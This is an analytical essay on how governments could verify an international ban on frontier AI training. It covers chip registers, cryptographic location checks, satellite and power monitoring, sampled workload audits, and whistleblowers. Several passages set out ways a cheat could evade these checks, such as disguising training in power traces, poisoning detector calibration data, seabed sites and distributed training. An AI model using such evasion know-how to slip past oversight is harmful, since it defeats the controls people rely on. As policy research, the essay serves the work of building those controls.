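Governments also had better evidence for that fear than they have for fearing superintelligence, because they had seen Hiroshima. Prominent AI researchers in both the United States and China have signed a statement comparing the risk from AI to that of nuclear war. President Trump, who objects to global control of AI, evidently doesn't share their view. Finke reasonably assumes that governments willing to negotiate a halt would already be afraid, but this doesn't explain what would frighten them.

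If the United States and China were less afraid, they might still agree to something smaller. Daley proposes that they declare their large training runs to each other without capping them. Each country would be less likely to be surprised by the other, without having to give anything up. But the leading country would have little reason to join if it expected its lead to become permanent.

### Where AI resembles these weapons

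The closest parallel is between AI chips and nuclear material. Both are scarce, physical and hard to make, so inspectors can count them. Baker (2023), cited in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, studied nuclear verification and argued that verifying AI could become about as manageable if governments concentrated on chips and prepared early. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) sets out this argument. AI should be easier in one respect, because perhaps three factories make the central component of advanced AI chips, whereas the IAEA monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities.

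Eight kilograms of plutonium is about as dangerous today as it was in 1970. But if algorithms keep improving at the rate the institute's draft assumes, the number of chips large enough to concern inspectors will fall by about two-thirds every year. The nuclear inspectorate also took decades to build, and Iraq nearly got a bomb while the inspectors were still learning.

A large training run, like a nuclear test, is hard to hide completely. But it produces no seismic waves that can be detected from other continents, so outsiders would have to watch the sites themselves. Early detection also matters more for training runs. A country that detects a secret nuclear test can still respond before its rival has built an arsenal, but by the time anyone discovers a finished training run, the developer may have copied the model to other places.

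AI is more like biology in having many civilian uses. Daley notes that a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and a data centre can likewise serve customers, scientists and the armed forces on the same day. Microbes and model files are also both easy to copy once someone has them. But making the most advanced models still takes a large industrial site, while a biological weapons laboratory can fit inside an ordinary building.

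The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best precedent for inspecting private companies, which develop nearly all advanced AI. Its inspectors visit commercial plants under rules that protect trade secrets, and AI firms could ask for similar protection. The inspectors also verify that chemical weapons are destroyed, which would be much harder to do for AI models. They can watch a furnace destroy a tonne of sarin, but they couldn't confirm that a company that deletes a model has kept no copy. To stop anyone from using a hidden copy, governments would have to control the chips needed to run it.

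## Finding undeclared AI chips and data centres

Nuclear inspectors in Iraq missed a secret weapons programme because they checked only what the government had declared. Inspectors enforcing a ban on AI production could make the same mistake if they visited only the data centres they had been told about.

Enforcers could search for undeclared chips or for the buildings that house them. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), of the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, examined eight proposals for controlling AI through its hardware. They concluded that if the rules covered smaller groups of chips, the search for hidden buildings would fail first, while counting new chips and monitoring known ones would stay practical even for quite small groups.

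### Factory, customs and bank records

Inspectors could start counting chips at the factory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) reports that fewer than 20 plants fabricate the most advanced chips. Only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could put cameras in these plants, count parts at each stage, and check that nobody secretly sells chips labelled defective. A register would then record each chip's owner and location, and every sale would require an update.

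Scher and Thiergart think governments could set up a register within a year if they treated AI as urgently as the United States treated terrorism after 11 September 2001. They assume the same urgency in their other time estimates and have low confidence in most of them.

Counting chips at the factory would miss every chip sold before the count began. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. Epoch AI attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming owners, and the remaining 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more work would identify most of these owners but still leave about a million chips unaccounted for. Even when inspectors know who owns a chip, they may not know which building it is in. Companies that sell cooling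 and electrical equipment could help inspectors find it, because a data centre needs many specialised parts besides chips.

Customs records can show that chips are going somewhere they shouldn't. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap is consistent with smuggling, though countries sometimes classify or value the same goods differently. It points investigators to a trade route but doesn't identify a company or a building. The gap came to light late, in September 2026. A project that used domestically made chips wouldn't leave one.

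Banks could report unusual payments for AI hardware, as American banks already report suspected money laundering. In the early 2010s, one bank's report exposed an international bribery scheme and led to the seizure of more than $100 million (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, 2024). Scher and Thiergart think financial intelligence could be ready within a year. Buyers can hide behind shell companies, as chip smugglers already do, so investigators would often have to find out who controls the company behind a payment.

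### Location checks built into chips

A chip can also help to prove where it is. Many modern AI chips contain a secret cryptographic key that identifies them. A server at a known location sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with its key, and the server measures how long the exchange takes. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds proves the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres away. Internet signals travel slower than light and rarely take a direct route, so the real distance is usually much shorter. Servers in several places can narrow the location further, though not to a particular building.

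A chip's owner can delay its reply to a location check to make the chip seem further away, but can't make the reply arrive early. To fake a location, the owner would have to extract the chip's key and put it in a device in a permitted country. Researchers have already demonstrated these checks on Nvidia's H100, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. But Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could protect their keys from the most capable governments. They estimate that a working system would take two to four years. If it needed new chips, those would take more than another year to become a large share of the chips in use.

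Inspectors might protect older chips sooner by sealing each one in an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone breaks in, but they would have to find the chips first.

Location checks also work only if the chip responds. If thousands of chips in one country stopped responding at the same time, inspectors would know that something was wrong but not where the chips had gone.

### The Chip Security Act

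The United States is close to requiring location checks on exported AI chips. Members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a House committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. Congressional leaders have since agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill. Tim Scott, the last senator whose consent they needed, agreed on 3 December, as The Business Times' *US Congress moves closer to adopting tougher China AI chip curbs* reports. Congress had not passed the defence bill as of 5 December, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

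The Act would require chipmakers to track where their advanced chips are and to tell the government if they suspect any have reached a forbidden user. They could use inspections, sworn statements or signals from the chips. Signals are the hardest of these to evade, and a Washington research centre concluded in September that they are also the cheapest, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Sworn statements would do little to stop smugglers who fill warehouses with dummy servers.

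The chip industry's trade association opposed the bill in March, partly because it thought the requirements might be unworkable. Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia told him privately, but never in writing, that it could meet them. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that the checks could give attackers a new way into the systems that use the chips.

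On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. That is about 0.5% of the chips Epoch AI counted.

The Act would cover only part of what a production ban needs. It applies to chips sent abroad, so it would not track those in American data centres, where many leading developers train their models. It would let officials locate a diverted chip but not switch it off. Foster plans to propose a stricter bill next year, requiring advanced chips to confirm that they have a valid licence before they can run.

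### Satellites and heat

Governments can start looking for undeclared data centres by satellite immediately, without anyone's permission. A site with 10,000 H100s needs about 10 megawatts of power and could fit into a building of 2,000 square metres. It would probably need a row of cooling towers, which are rare on buildings that small. Joshua Clymer's image-recognition program, which Koopmanschap and Barten describe, identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four that were smaller. The test was very small, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

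Public searches have found much less. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers only about 15% of the world's AI chips. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI acknowledges that the catalogue is missing many sites below 100 megawatts, which could add up to a lot of computing power. Even when Epoch AI understands a building well, it may not know which company is using the chips inside.

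Infrared cameras can detect heat from a building whose purpose is otherwise unclear. Wasil and colleagues consider this promising because a data centre produces so much heat that it is hard to mask, but a government could put the site underground or release the heat into a large body of water. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a seabed site could carry out a training run on 100,000 H100-equivalents, but only under demanding conditions. Satellites would probably detect its construction. Once it was running, infrared cameras would be unlikely to detect it except in very shallow or calm water, though maintenance ships might give it away. An underground site would be easier to maintain, and its builders could pass off the work as mining, but it would probably be easier to detect after construction.

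### Electricity use

With the rest of their server equipment, 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, so the 660,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates smugglers took to China would draw about 860 megawatts, nearly the output of a large nuclear reactor. The real figure is lower because many of the smuggled chips are newer than the H100. Scher and Thiergart report that chips' performance per watt improves about 1.6-fold each year, so chips one year newer would need about 540 megawatts for the same work, and chips two years newer about 335. The smuggled chips have many owners, so no single power line carries all of that electricity.

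An electricity company can look for customers whose demand is high and almost constant. Data centres fit this pattern, but so do smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines. The United States alone had 137 large cryptocurrency mines by one official count, some drawing hundreds of megawatts. Electricity records are therefore more useful for checking a suspicious building than for finding one. Obtaining them also requires the electricity company's cooperation or a spy's help, and a government running its own secret project would not let the company cooperate.

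A hidden site could make its own power, but that can attract attention too. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from the If Anyone Builds It website for a book by two leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that running 10,000 advanced chips on diesel would take about one tanker truck of fuel a day, and 200,000 chips would take 20. A military could avoid the trucks by using naval reactors. Scher and Thiergart point out that the United States has at least 100 of these, each producing tens to low hundreds of megawatts of electricity.

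### Intelligence and whistleblowers

People who work on a secret project can reveal things that satellites can't detect, such as who is using the chips and what for. Other countries learned about the Soviet biological weapons programme mostly from defectors. Intelligence agencies already recruit informants and intercept messages, so this method could start at once too.

Governments can also pay for information. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, gives whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties that result from their evidence. Three whistleblowers shared $83 million after exposing misuse of customers' money by the bank Merrill Lynch, according to Wasil and colleagues. In May 2026, the Senate passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would reward people who report illegal chip exports. The House has not voted on it (WTFVote, *Stop Stealing our Chips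 Act*), and the bill will lapse if the House doesn't act before the new Congress meets in January.

A reward is less useful to someone whose government reads their messages and won't let them travel. Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors regularly interview staff in person, so that employees don't have to initiate contact. This works only for people the inspectors know about. Scher and Thiergart propose keeping track of the hundreds or thousands of experts who could contribute to advanced AI or chip design, because several of them disappearing from view at the same time might be a warning sign.

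### Why small sites are harder to find

Smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings. The descriptions below come mostly from Koopmanschap and Barten, and the last row gives the limit on unmonitored chips in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement.

| H100-equivalents at one site | Approximate power | What is visible from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 130 megawatts | A very large building with its own high-voltage lines |
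| 10,000 | 10 to 13 megawatts | Cooling towers on a fairly small building |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A shipping container with ordinary air conditioning |
| 16 | 0.02 megawatts | Nothing unusual |

There are also many more small buildings to check. A 2023 estimate puts the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at 335 to 1,325, and the number above 0.1 megawatts at 10,000 to 30,000. If a search wrongly flagged only 1% of those above 0.1 megawatts, inspectors would have 100 to 300 false alarms to investigate. These figures don't include the millions of shops, offices and workshops that use as much electricity as 100 chips.

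Suppose a government splits 100,000 chips among 20 sites, each with 5,000 chips and drawing about as much power as 5,500 American homes. Inspectors need to find only one site to learn that the government has cheated. If they had a 57% chance of finding a single large site within a year, splitting it would lower the government's risk of being caught only if each small site had less than about a 4% chance of discovery. That is plausible if inspectors can't recognise sites of that size in satellite images. Finding one site also might not lead inspectors to the other 19.

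For these reasons, Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for buildings. Every forbidden training run needs chips, however its organisers arrange them, and only a few factories can make them. Searching for data centres would also mean inspecting many that have nothing to do with AI, including some that run secret government networks. They would still search for buildings as a second line of defence, and they think such a search might be enough if only sites with more than 50,000 chips were dangerous.

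### Combining the methods

Wasil and colleagues recommend combining several methods, so that one may catch what another misses. Nobody knows the real detection rates, but suppose that in a given year supply records have a 20% chance of exposing a covert project, satellites 15%, electricity data 10%, and intelligence and whistleblowers together 30%.

If the four methods are independent, the chance that all of them miss the project is 0.80 × 0.85 × 0.90 × 0.70, or about 0.43. Inspectors therefore have a 57% chance of finding it within a year. The chance that they miss it three years in a row is 0.43³, or about 0.08, so over three years they have a 92% chance of finding it.

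But the methods may fail together. A government that is good at hiding a building is probably also good at hiding its electricity use and controlling its staff. Suppose half of all covert projects are so well hidden that none of the four methods can ever find them, and that each method is twice as likely as before to find the rest. Each method's average success rate stays the same, but the combined results get worse:

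| | Found within one year | Found within three years |
|---|---|---|
| The methods are independent | 57% | 92% |
| Half of projects are beyond every method | 43% | 50% |
| The other methods find only what insiders would reveal anyway, and a project that escapes once always escapes | 30% | 30% |

In the second case, two more years of searching add only seven percentage points. Inspectors would gain more from a method that works against the well-hidden half. Counting chips at the factory might work, because it doesn't depend on how well anyone hides a building.

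### Would governments simply run covert projects?

Critics of an international halt often object that governments, particularly China's, would sign the agreement and then build superintelligence in secret. In a reply published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the author guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring, but is optimistic that this would not be enough for a serious project.

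A hidden stock of chips would shrink as chips broke down. The author knows of no good estimate of how long that takes, but Meta's experience suggests it is slow. When Meta trained a large model in 2024, it recorded about one hardware failure for every 50,000 hours of chip use, or one failure per chip about every six years. Even if every failure destroyed a chip, the stock would lose only about a sixth of its chips each year. Meanwhile, algorithms have been getting about three times as efficient each year.

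Limits on chips alone would not slow algorithmic progress enough, because about two-thirds of recent algorithmic innovations needed less computing power than 16 H100s provide, according to early research that MIRI cites. The reply suggests watching people instead. Its guess is that algorithms would improve at about a third of the present rate if the 500 most important researchers stopped. Even then, a hidden stock of chips could do about a fifth more each year than the year before, even as some of the chips failed.

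The guess also assumes that human researchers drive progress. According to the reply, checking would become harder if AI systems took over much of the research. METR estimated in November 2026 that they were already speeding up research considerably.

MIRI's main answer to this objection is that leaders who feared superintelligence enough would not want to build it in secret. They would accept intrusive inspections and threaten severe punishment for anyone who refused. This is persuasive for governments that share the fear, but the objection concerns governments that sign without sharing it, or that think superintelligence is dangerous only if careless rivals build it.

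Criminals might not share the fear either. A commenter on the reply asked what would stop a Latin American drug cartel from buying surplus chips and hiring researchers. One of the agreement's drafters answered that there would be few surplus chips, since companies could still use theirs to run existing models, and that governments would treat the cartel much as they treat terrorists seeking weapons of mass destruction. A cartel would also have to hide the project from the host country's government, unless it had bribed officials there.

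Estimates of how much AI computing power a government could hide vary widely. In Plan A, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the United States and China agree to slow AI development together. China could secretly divert 0.1 to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power in this scenario if it began a year before the deal, according to a passage that a commenter quotes under *Additional research for Plan A*. The median estimate was 1.5 million H100-equivalents before any detection. That median is three times MIRI's upper guess, mainly because the scenario assumes far more chips than exist today.

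A covert project is less dangerous under Plan A than under a ban, because Plan A allows declared projects to continue under supervision. Rodriguez and Cox, who summarise the plan, write that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep up with the declared ones. Under a complete halt, the declared projects would stop, so even a slow covert project could eventually overtake everyone else.

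It would also be hard to know how far such a project had got. MIRI's reply mentions one possible solution, in which international authorities run a closely supervised project with as many chips as they think a cheat might have. The author is torn about this because the authorities might build what they feared someone else was building.

### Training spread over many sites

A hidden government project would once have needed most of its chips in one place, because training depended on fast connections between them. Newer methods let separate groups of chips work alone for longer and exchange much less data. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) described it as unclear whether this training could keep up with the largest data centres.

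In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026), of MIRI, reached a more worrying conclusion. He built a simulator from published experiments to test whether a developer could train a forbidden model using only sites small enough to escape registration. In the simulations, the developer could exceed every limit in the laws and proposals he considered, including MIRI's own draft. At the scale he examined most closely, training across many sites cost about three times as much as training at one. This penalty grows as a project adds sites, so a run at the scale of the largest recent models could cost billions of dollars, which few companies would pay, though a government might be willing to.

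The results for the largest runs are the least certain, because Rahman had to extrapolate far beyond the biggest published run of this kind, which used about 5 × 10^23 operations. He also made some assumptions that favour the cheat, such as that good training data is plentiful. The main finding seems fairly safe at the draft's strict limit, which is only about twice the size of that published run.

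Rahman doubts that governments could stop distributed training by watching internet traffic or restricting connection speeds. Tracking chips would work better, because a distributed run wastes computing power and so needs more chips. He would also register groups of chips by their memory as well as their speed, and use whistleblowers and surprise inspections. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that if distributed training keeps improving, it could become impossible within a decade to detect large runs physically. It also describes the view of a sceptic, Mueller, that controlling AI through computing power would mean controlling all networked computers. His claim goes further than the evidence, since ordinary computers are still poor substitutes for AI chips, but it would become more plausible if the number of AI chips needed kept falling.

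### How much time a covert project needs

Even the low end of MIRI's guess, 10,000 H100-equivalents, is far more than the draft agreement can tolerate. In one place and at the speed assumed earlier, these chips would reach the agreement's strict limit of 10^24 operations in a little over a day. Rahman cites an Epoch AI estimate that training OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, took about 6.6 × 10^25 operations, which the same chips could perform in about eleven weeks.

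With the four independent methods in the example, inspectors would have only a 16% chance of discovering the project during those eleven weeks. But a project takes much longer than its final training run, because its organisers also have to acquire chips, prepare a site, recruit people and run smaller experiments. The largest AI data centres take up to two years to go from empty land to operation, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Over two years, the same four methods would have an 82% chance of finding the project, or 49% if half of all projects were undetectable by any of them.

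A government that prepared before signing would avoid most of that exposure. If it already had a hidden site, trained staff and unregistered chips, inspectors might have only the weeks of the training run to find the site. Governments could reduce this risk by registering chips now, before they agree on any ban. Each year without a register adds millions of chips that inspectors would later have to trace.

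## Checking what declared data centres compute

Even if inspectors knew where every AI chip was, they wouldn't know what the chips were doing, because the same hardware trains new models and runs existing ones. A company could promise to use 10,000 H100s only to serve customers, then divert them to training for a little over a day and reach the strict training limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement.

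Inspectors could make the company declare what it ran and then check the declaration. They would have to check it without learning how the company's models work, because neither companies nor governments would give those secrets to a rival.

### One check, from declaration to verdict

Suppose the operator of 10,000 H100s says that for 30 days it used them only to answer customers' questions with an approved model. That is 7.2 million available chip-hours. The check below combines methods from *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, and *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

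1. While the chips work, the operator logs the code, the model, the questions and the answers. It immediately gives inspectors a *cryptographic commitment* to each part of the log, a short string of characters computed from the data. The string doesn't reveal the data, but any later change to the log would produce a different string.
2. At the end of the month, the inspectors pick 100 parts of the log at random. The operator has already committed to every part, so it can't tidy up the ones they pick.
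3. The operator sends those parts, encrypted, to a data centre that both sides trust. Computers there confirm that the parts match the commitments, run the declared work again and compare the answers.
4. The same computers check that the work was allowed, for instance that the model is the approved one and that nobody has trained it further.
5. The inspectors estimate how many chip-hours the declared work needed and compare the total with the 7.2 million available.

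If the answers match and the hours add up, the operator passes. Otherwise, the inspectors can ask for an explanation, investigate further or demand that the operator pause its chips.

A secret run at the draft's strict limit would use about 280,000 chip-hours, or 4% of the month's total. If the operator covered it with invented log entries, a sample of 100 parts would have a 98% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.96^100). With 50,000 chips, the same run would use only 0.8% of the month's total, and the chance would fall to about 55%.

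A repeated computation may not match the original exactly, because chips introduce small random differences. Baker and colleagues think operators could remove these differences with little overhead when running a model. For training, inspectors would have to allow for some mismatch, though in some experiments the random differences were small compared with the signs of cheating.

Operators could also fake training records. Their code might appear to train a model while copying in parameters they had prepared earlier. To make this harder, inspectors could require a random starting point and a random order for the data, then test whether the model shows signs of having memorised the data it has just processed. Researchers have tested these defences only in a few experiments.

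It is harder to catch an operator that did the declared work but exaggerates how long it took. Every repeated computation gives the right answer, so inspectors have to rely on their estimate of the hours:

chip-hours needed = declared operations ÷ (a chip's top speed in operations per hour × the share of that speed the work can reach)

Suppose the inspectors believe the work can reach at most 50% of top speed, but the operator has found a way to reach 52%. The operator finishes the work in 6.92 million chip-hours and has about 280,000 left, enough for the secret run. Chips run at anywhere from under 1% to about 90% of top speed, depending on the work, so the inspectors could easily be wrong by two percentage points.

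This method is better at ruling out much larger runs. At the speed assumed here, training GPT-5 would have taken about 18 million chip-hours, which the operator could hardly hide in a month when its chips provide only 7.2 million. Baker and colleagues designed their proposals to detect violations that occupy thousands of chips for several months. Even 2,000 H100s would do about fifteen times as much computation in three months as the draft's strict limit allows, so a system that met their goal could still miss smaller runs that the draft forbids.

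### How the operator's secrets stay secret

The inspectors would supply the computers in the trusted data centre and guard them against tampering, so that the operator couldn't rig the result. The operator would control the building's exits and outside connections, and might line the walls with metal to block radio signals, so that only the verdict could leave. Both sides would review the testing program beforehand, though the inspectors could keep some test questions secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

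Some recent AI chips can do part of this themselves through *confidential computing*. They keep data encrypted, release it only to a program that both sides have approved, and then sign the result. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted this in confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined.

If automatic tests couldn't settle a dispute, Harack and colleagues suggest that human assessors could examine the secret material and then live apart from most of society for a time. They would put the trusted data centre in a neutral country and perhaps let either side erase its contents in an emergency. They consider the feasibility of such a building one of the main uncertainties in verifying AI agreements, and nobody has publicly shown how to secure one against the most capable governments.

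If such a data centre worked, it would ease the problem that Coe and Vaynman found in arms control, where inspections thorough enough to deter cheating also expose military secrets.

### Measuring power

During training, chips alternate between calculating and exchanging their adjustments to the model, usually about once a second, and a site's electricity use rises and falls with this cycle. Answering many customers at once produces a less regular pattern. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested whether a single meter for a whole site could detect the difference.

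In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1% false-alarm rate. Only one of the eight disguises tested worked well: drastically varying the amount of work from one training step to the next. It hid up to 73% of five-minute readings, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87% of the runs. In small experiments, training with this disguise also took 93 to 267% more computation to produce an equally good model. The 10,000 chips in the example would then need two to four days instead of a little over one, which gives inspectors more time to notice.

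Kimpson and colleagues had no readings from a real data centre, and other work with a regular cycle could set off the alarm. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) did measure a real chip, an Nvidia H200, using a sensor clamped around its power cable. Earlier researchers had taught software to recognise AI training from examples. The software was right 97 or 98% of the time, but it detected only 43% of training when the training was disguised in a way the examples hadn't included. Kimpson instead recorded the chip's current during permitted work and flagged any readings that looked different.

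The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, across five kinds of disguise. It also caught all 188 episodes in which the chip switched between training and serving customers, after a median of three seconds. However, the model was tiny by current standards, and the test did not include an operator who kept adjusting the disguise to beat the detector.

An operator could also sabotage the recordings of permitted work used to set the alarm's sensitivity. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 in these recordings, the system missed all training hidden in one particular way. It raised no false alarms that might have warned the inspectors, and it still passed a test with undisguised training. Inspectors would therefore need to supervise the original recordings closely.

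The system raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate per chip, 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate from, but even a rate a hundred times lower would produce about 270 a day. Inspectors could reduce their workload by responding only when many chips set off alarms together, as they would in a large training run.

### Restricting connections and securing chips

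Inspectors could also make large training runs impractical by limiting the speed of the connections between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another but a very slow link to everything else. A group producing 100,000 tokens of text a second would send out about 0.4 megabytes a second. To train a 100-billion-parameter model with other groups, it might have to send 200 gigabytes of adjustments after a single step, which would take nearly six days at that rate.

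Inspectors could enforce this limit without seeing anyone's code. But newer training methods exchange far less data, and services that produce video need faster links than those that produce text. The group could also train alone. At the speed used above, 128 H100s would reach the draft's strict limit in about three months.

MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's report suggests using chips that can run models but can't train them. Some companies already sell chips specialised for running models. These chips would probably be inefficient at training, but a determined government might use them for training anyway.

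Another option is to attach a secure processor to each existing chip. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory, control which other chips it communicates with, and destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years.

Secure hardware could also prevent violations by keeping chips locked until inspectors approve a training plan. This has a large advantage over checking the logs afterwards, when a forbidden model might already exist. But it would let whoever issues the licences to unlock the chips shut down another country's AI, so governments might insist that several parties share that power.

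### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues organise these methods, together with some that rely on people, into six layers:

| Layer | What it contributes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Signed records of the code and data each chip used | Hard to repair after manufacture |
| Network taps | Samples of the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned equipment |
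| Power meters and other sensors, plus repeated computations | An estimate of total use to compare with the declared work | Imprecise |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from employees who know of violations | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
| Interviews | Contradictions in employees' accounts | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Evidence that doesn't depend on the operator's cooperation | Other countries may be unable to confirm it |

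A complete layer must confirm that the declared work took place and was allowed, and rule out both other work on the declared chips and the existence of hidden chips. In principle, any one complete layer would be enough if the other five failed, but none is ready to be relied on alone. Baker and colleagues expect that operators could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress, and they say it is unclear how effective the other three are.

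A cheat would also exploit the inspectors' weakest check. If inspectors had a 90% chance of catching false logs but only a 40% chance of finding hidden chips, the cheat would hide chips, and perfecting the log checks would barely help.

Some layers would probably fail together, because network taps and power meters both rely on trusted computers to analyse what they record. Someone who compromised those computers could defeat both. Inspectors could then use the chips' own records, if the chips were secure. That is a big assumption, since a graduate student with a laptop broke one of Intel's certified security modules in 2020. Replacing four million flawed H100s would cost about $120 billion. If the chips proved insecure, inspectors could fall back on power meters and repeated computations, which use separate equipment.

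The three layers that rely on people could all fail in a country where the police watch AI researchers closely, so the best backup for them is probably a technical layer. Likewise, the best backup for a technical layer is probably one that relies on people. An engineer who wanted to secretly alter a chip's design would normally need approval from several colleagues, any of whom might talk. OpenAI credited 287 people with work on GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 with work on Gemini. Those numbers could fall as AI takes over more of the research, leaving fewer potential whistleblowers.

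Network taps also produce too much data to store in full. A tap that copied 100 gigabytes a second would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so inspectors would have to keep random samples or much shorter fingerprints of the data. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes fingerprinting everything that enters or leaves a group of chips. The fingerprints would be evidence of what the chips processed, but someone would still have to decide whether that work was legal.

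### What governments could verify now

Harack and colleagues assumed difficult conditions. In their scenario, training works well across many small sites, algorithms improve quickly, and treaties may have to cover secret military uses. They judged several kinds of agreement:

| Agreement | Could governments verify it today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share AI chips or knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
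| Pool resources for a joint project | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

A production ban belongs in the fourth row. Governments could start with the leading chips that already support confidential computing. For other chips, they could install network equipment that makes cryptographic commitments about all the traffic. The report says that engineers might build and install such equipment after as little as several months of focused work, but that the cost and difficulty of doing so everywhere are unknown. New security features inside chips would take years, because manufacturers would have to redesign the chips and then replace a large share of those in use.

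Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about acting early. They argue that governments can often make up for missing technology by giving inspectors more access, for example by letting them work inside data centres. That would be quicker, but it would expose the secrets that the technology is meant to protect.

Drones and other mobile military devices are the hardest case. An inspector who examined a drone to confirm that its AI couldn't fire a weapon would also learn things that might help an enemy defeat it. The drone's owner could also install different software the next day. A lock that prevented this would also prevent legitimate updates, and no army wants a weapon that might shut down in battle because of a suspected violation. The device could keep a sealed log for inspection after a war, but that would be too late to prevent the damage from a violation.

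These devices matter less to a production ban than to a use ban, since nobody trains frontier models on devices such as drones. Military data centres are a bigger problem because they could run the same kinds of training as commercial ones, and governments would be much less willing to let inspectors near them.

### What a limit on training compute misses

Even if inspectors could measure every training run perfectly, a fixed compute limit would weaken as algorithms improved. If the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, after two years a run of 10^24 operations can achieve what once took 9 × 10^24.

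The threefold rate comes from MIRI's 2025 draft and may be out of date, since METR's November 2026 estimate points to faster progress. But METR measured what models could do, not how much compute they needed to do it, so its estimate can't simply replace the threefold rate. The table shows how much the rate matters. Its last column uses Epoch AI's estimate that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25 operations to train.

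| Yearly fall in the compute needed | What a fixed limit admits after two years | Time until a run at the strict limit could match GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 4 times the limit | 6.0 years |
| Threefold | 9 times the limit | 3.8 years |
| Fivefold | 25 times the limit | 2.6 years |
| Tenfold | 100 times the limit | 1.8 years |

These figures assume that better algorithms help small runs as much as large ones, which may not be true. Governments could lower the limit each year to keep pace, but inspectors would then have to detect ever smaller runs. At the threefold rate, a forbidden run on the 10,000 chips in the earlier example would shrink from 4% of a month's work to 0.4% in two years. Baker and colleagues doubt that controlling compute could keep a given capability out of reach indefinitely. They see verification as a way to gain time to prepare defences.

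A developer can also start with an existing model. Someone could download gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10^24 operations to train, and train it for another 5 × 10^22. Under a rule that counted only the new operations, this run would fall far below the strict limit, but a rule that also counted the original training would forbid even a tiny adjustment. Harack and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to control further training fully once many people have copies of a model.

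Training limits also don't cover the computation a model uses to answer questions. A model can often solve harder problems if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts and picks the best. It may use a thousand times as much computation on a question without adding to its training total. On a power meter, this would look like ordinary permitted use.

Governments could limit how much computation each customer uses, but they would need to identify customers and stop them from splitting work between accounts. If governments restricted particular uses, such as designing weapons, inspectors would need access to people's questions and the answers. Inspectors might also have to check a large share of these exchanges, because a few answers could be enough to cause serious harm.

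### Bans on research

A ban on research into better algorithms would keep a compute limit effective for longer. MIRI guesses that stopping the 500 most important researchers would cut progress to a third of its present rate. If that is right, algorithms would improve about 1.4-fold a year instead of threefold, and it would be over 11 years, instead of just under four, before a training run at the strict limit could match GPT-5.

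Inspectors could monitor large experiments the same way as other training. If they could test code confidentially, they could also look for prohibited techniques. Harack and colleagues mention a possible ban on training methods that produce AI able to plan far ahead. But if most algorithmic innovations need as little computing power as MIRI believes, inspectors would never see that work in a data centre's logs.

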